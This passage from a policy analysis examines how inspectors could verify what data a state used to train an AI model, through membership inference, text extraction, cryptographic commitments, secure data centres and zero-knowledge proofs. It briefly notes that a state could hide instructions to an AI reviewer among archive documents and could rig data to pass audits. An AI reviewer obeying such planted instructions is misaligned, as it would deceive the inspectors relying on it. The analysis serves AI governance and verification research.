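When the two groups of text differed in kind, the scores of methods that need no labelled examples shifted by as much as 0.42. State archives make this problem likely, because an inspector who compared police reports with newspaper articles might end up measuring how differently police and journalists write.

Methods that use more computing power do not do much better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 small models for comparison, but their attacks scored below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. The score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. A state that repeated a small set of its own records many times during fine-tuning might therefore be easier to catch, but inspectors would have to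 train their comparison models on samples of those records, which they would not have.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) argues that these tests can't provide sound evidence that a model was trained on a particular record. An accuser would need to show that the test would rarely give the same result for a model that never saw the record. Measuring that requires retraining the model without the record, which outsiders can't do for a large model whose data are secret. Zhang and colleagues think sound proof is possible if the data's owner plants something random in the data before training. For example, a publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article. If the model had never seen the article, the chance that it would assign that number a higher probability than any other nine-digit number would be about one in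 a billion.

In principle, someone could test whether a state trains a model on intercepted messages by sending messages that contain random numbers and checking whether the model has memorized the numbers. The test would work only if the state collected the messages, trained on them often enough for the model to memorize the numbers, and let the sender examine the model.

Extraction, or getting a model to reproduce its training text, gives stronger evidence because a long passage is very unlikely to match by chance. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4% from GPT-4.1. Across the 11 copyrighted books they tried, most attempts recovered 10% or less.

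If inspectors cannot extract a text from a model, that is weak evidence that the model was never trained on it. Extracting a text may not identify its source either, since *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that a model may have learned a passage from copies in other places. Famous novels have many such copies but tax files usually have none, so a model that reproduced a tax file would almost certainly have trained on government records. However, a model is much less likely to memorise a file that appeared only once in its training data.

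All of these tests start from a text that the inspectors already have. Ahmed and colleagues had to supply the opening of each book and needed the real book to check the answer. Outsiders usually have neither for documents in a state archive. Exceptions include leaked files, letters their own government sent, and messages whose authors kept copies. With enough of these from one archive, an inspector could test whether a model was trained on it, but could not test for archives that nobody outside has seen.

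### Why an honest state might refuse

Choi and colleagues' procedure requires giving inspectors the data, the code and the model, and they leave the protection of those secrets to future work. A company might object because it wants to protect its methods, but a state that trained on its own files has a more serious reason. Medical records belong to patients who never agreed to let a foreign government read them, and NHS England would not let even the companies that supported Foresight see them. Intercepted calls would reveal whose phones an intelligence service taps and which languages it can process, and people who discovered they were being monitored would change how they communicate.

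*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the parties to an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear inspectors can. That works well only if honest states rarely refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of cheating states and 60% of honest ones would refuse to open their archives. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise a 5% suspicion of cheating to only about 7%. If there were a trustworthy check that protected secrets, and 90% of cheating states but only 10% of honest ones refused it, the ratio would be 9 and the suspicion would rise to about 32%. Such a check would therefore be useful even when a state refused it, because the refusal would be harder to excuse.

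### Checking without reading the files

Harack, Trager and colleagues combine several such methods in *Verification for International AI Governance*. While a model trains, the state's computers produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that commit the state to particular data without revealing them. The state later takes the data to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together, where neither side can read the other's files. Software there checks that the data match the commitments, runs the agreed tests and reports only the result.

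The cryptography is mature, but a dishonest developer can prepare its model and data to pass an audit if it learns which data the audit will use before committing to them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier schemes for certifying models. Most either left unclear when the developer learned which data the audit would use, or relied on the developer's data or model without verifying it.

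The neutral data centre is much less developed. Harack and colleagues say researchers still need to produce a roadmap towards one. Some leading AI chips already have confidential computing, a feature that lets parties run an agreed program on private data and see only its output. Relying on it means trusting the chip's maker, and it is hard to think of one that both the United States and China would trust. The alternative is to attach devices to the network between the chips. These could take as little as several months to design and install, but many questions about cost and difficulty remain. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

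Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to trust hardware. Such a proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data used in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning and to rules about where data came from. The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a thousand steps would take one chip up to three days, which would be manageable for a government. If the same ratio held for pretraining, proving a two-month run on the same machines would take more than 160 years.

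A person or an AI still has to judge what the data contain. An AI reviewer could read the files inside the secure computer and report only whether they break a rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of this kind of work as medium and estimates that it would take one to four years. The main risks it identifies are that a model capable enough for the task may not be trustworthy, and that people could manipulate it. A state preparing an archive for review could hide instructions to the reviewer among millions of documents.

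The answers inspectors receive can also leak secrets. If inspectors could ask whether an archive contained calls from a particular number, a "yes" would reveal the phone tap. The parties would have to agree on the questions beforehand and keep them general, such as how many tokens the data contain or what share of them is code.

Cold War inspectors had an easier version of this problem. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Watching the gate let each side look for banned missiles without studying how the other made the permitted ones. The nearest equivalent to a gate at a data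 centre is its network connection, but files can also leave on a disk, and a banned model looks much like a permitted one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

### Projects that nobody has declared

All these checks need a known model, data centre or developer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates two tasks, confirming that declared computing follows the rules and making sure there is no undeclared computing. Proofs of training data help with the first task, but a state running a secret data centre would leave its model off the list it gives inspectors.

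Checking declared chips still limits a hidden project. Inspectors would be monitoring the largest data centres, so the project could not safely use them and would have to do all its training on chips it had hidden.

Inspectors might also be able to demand access to a suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members call for a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say states are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally, and therefore propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. Their triggers draw on information such as power-grid data, chip exports and cloud use, so training on a state archive would not set them off unless the computing itself looked suspicious.

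If inspectors did reach a hidden site, they would have less evidence than Choi and colleagues assume. A covert project would have no reason to derive its random seed from its data or to record commitments, so its managers could destroy the real files and leave a false dataset behind. But if inspectors found the original files and the model together, they could test the files against the model and any checkpoints the project had kept.
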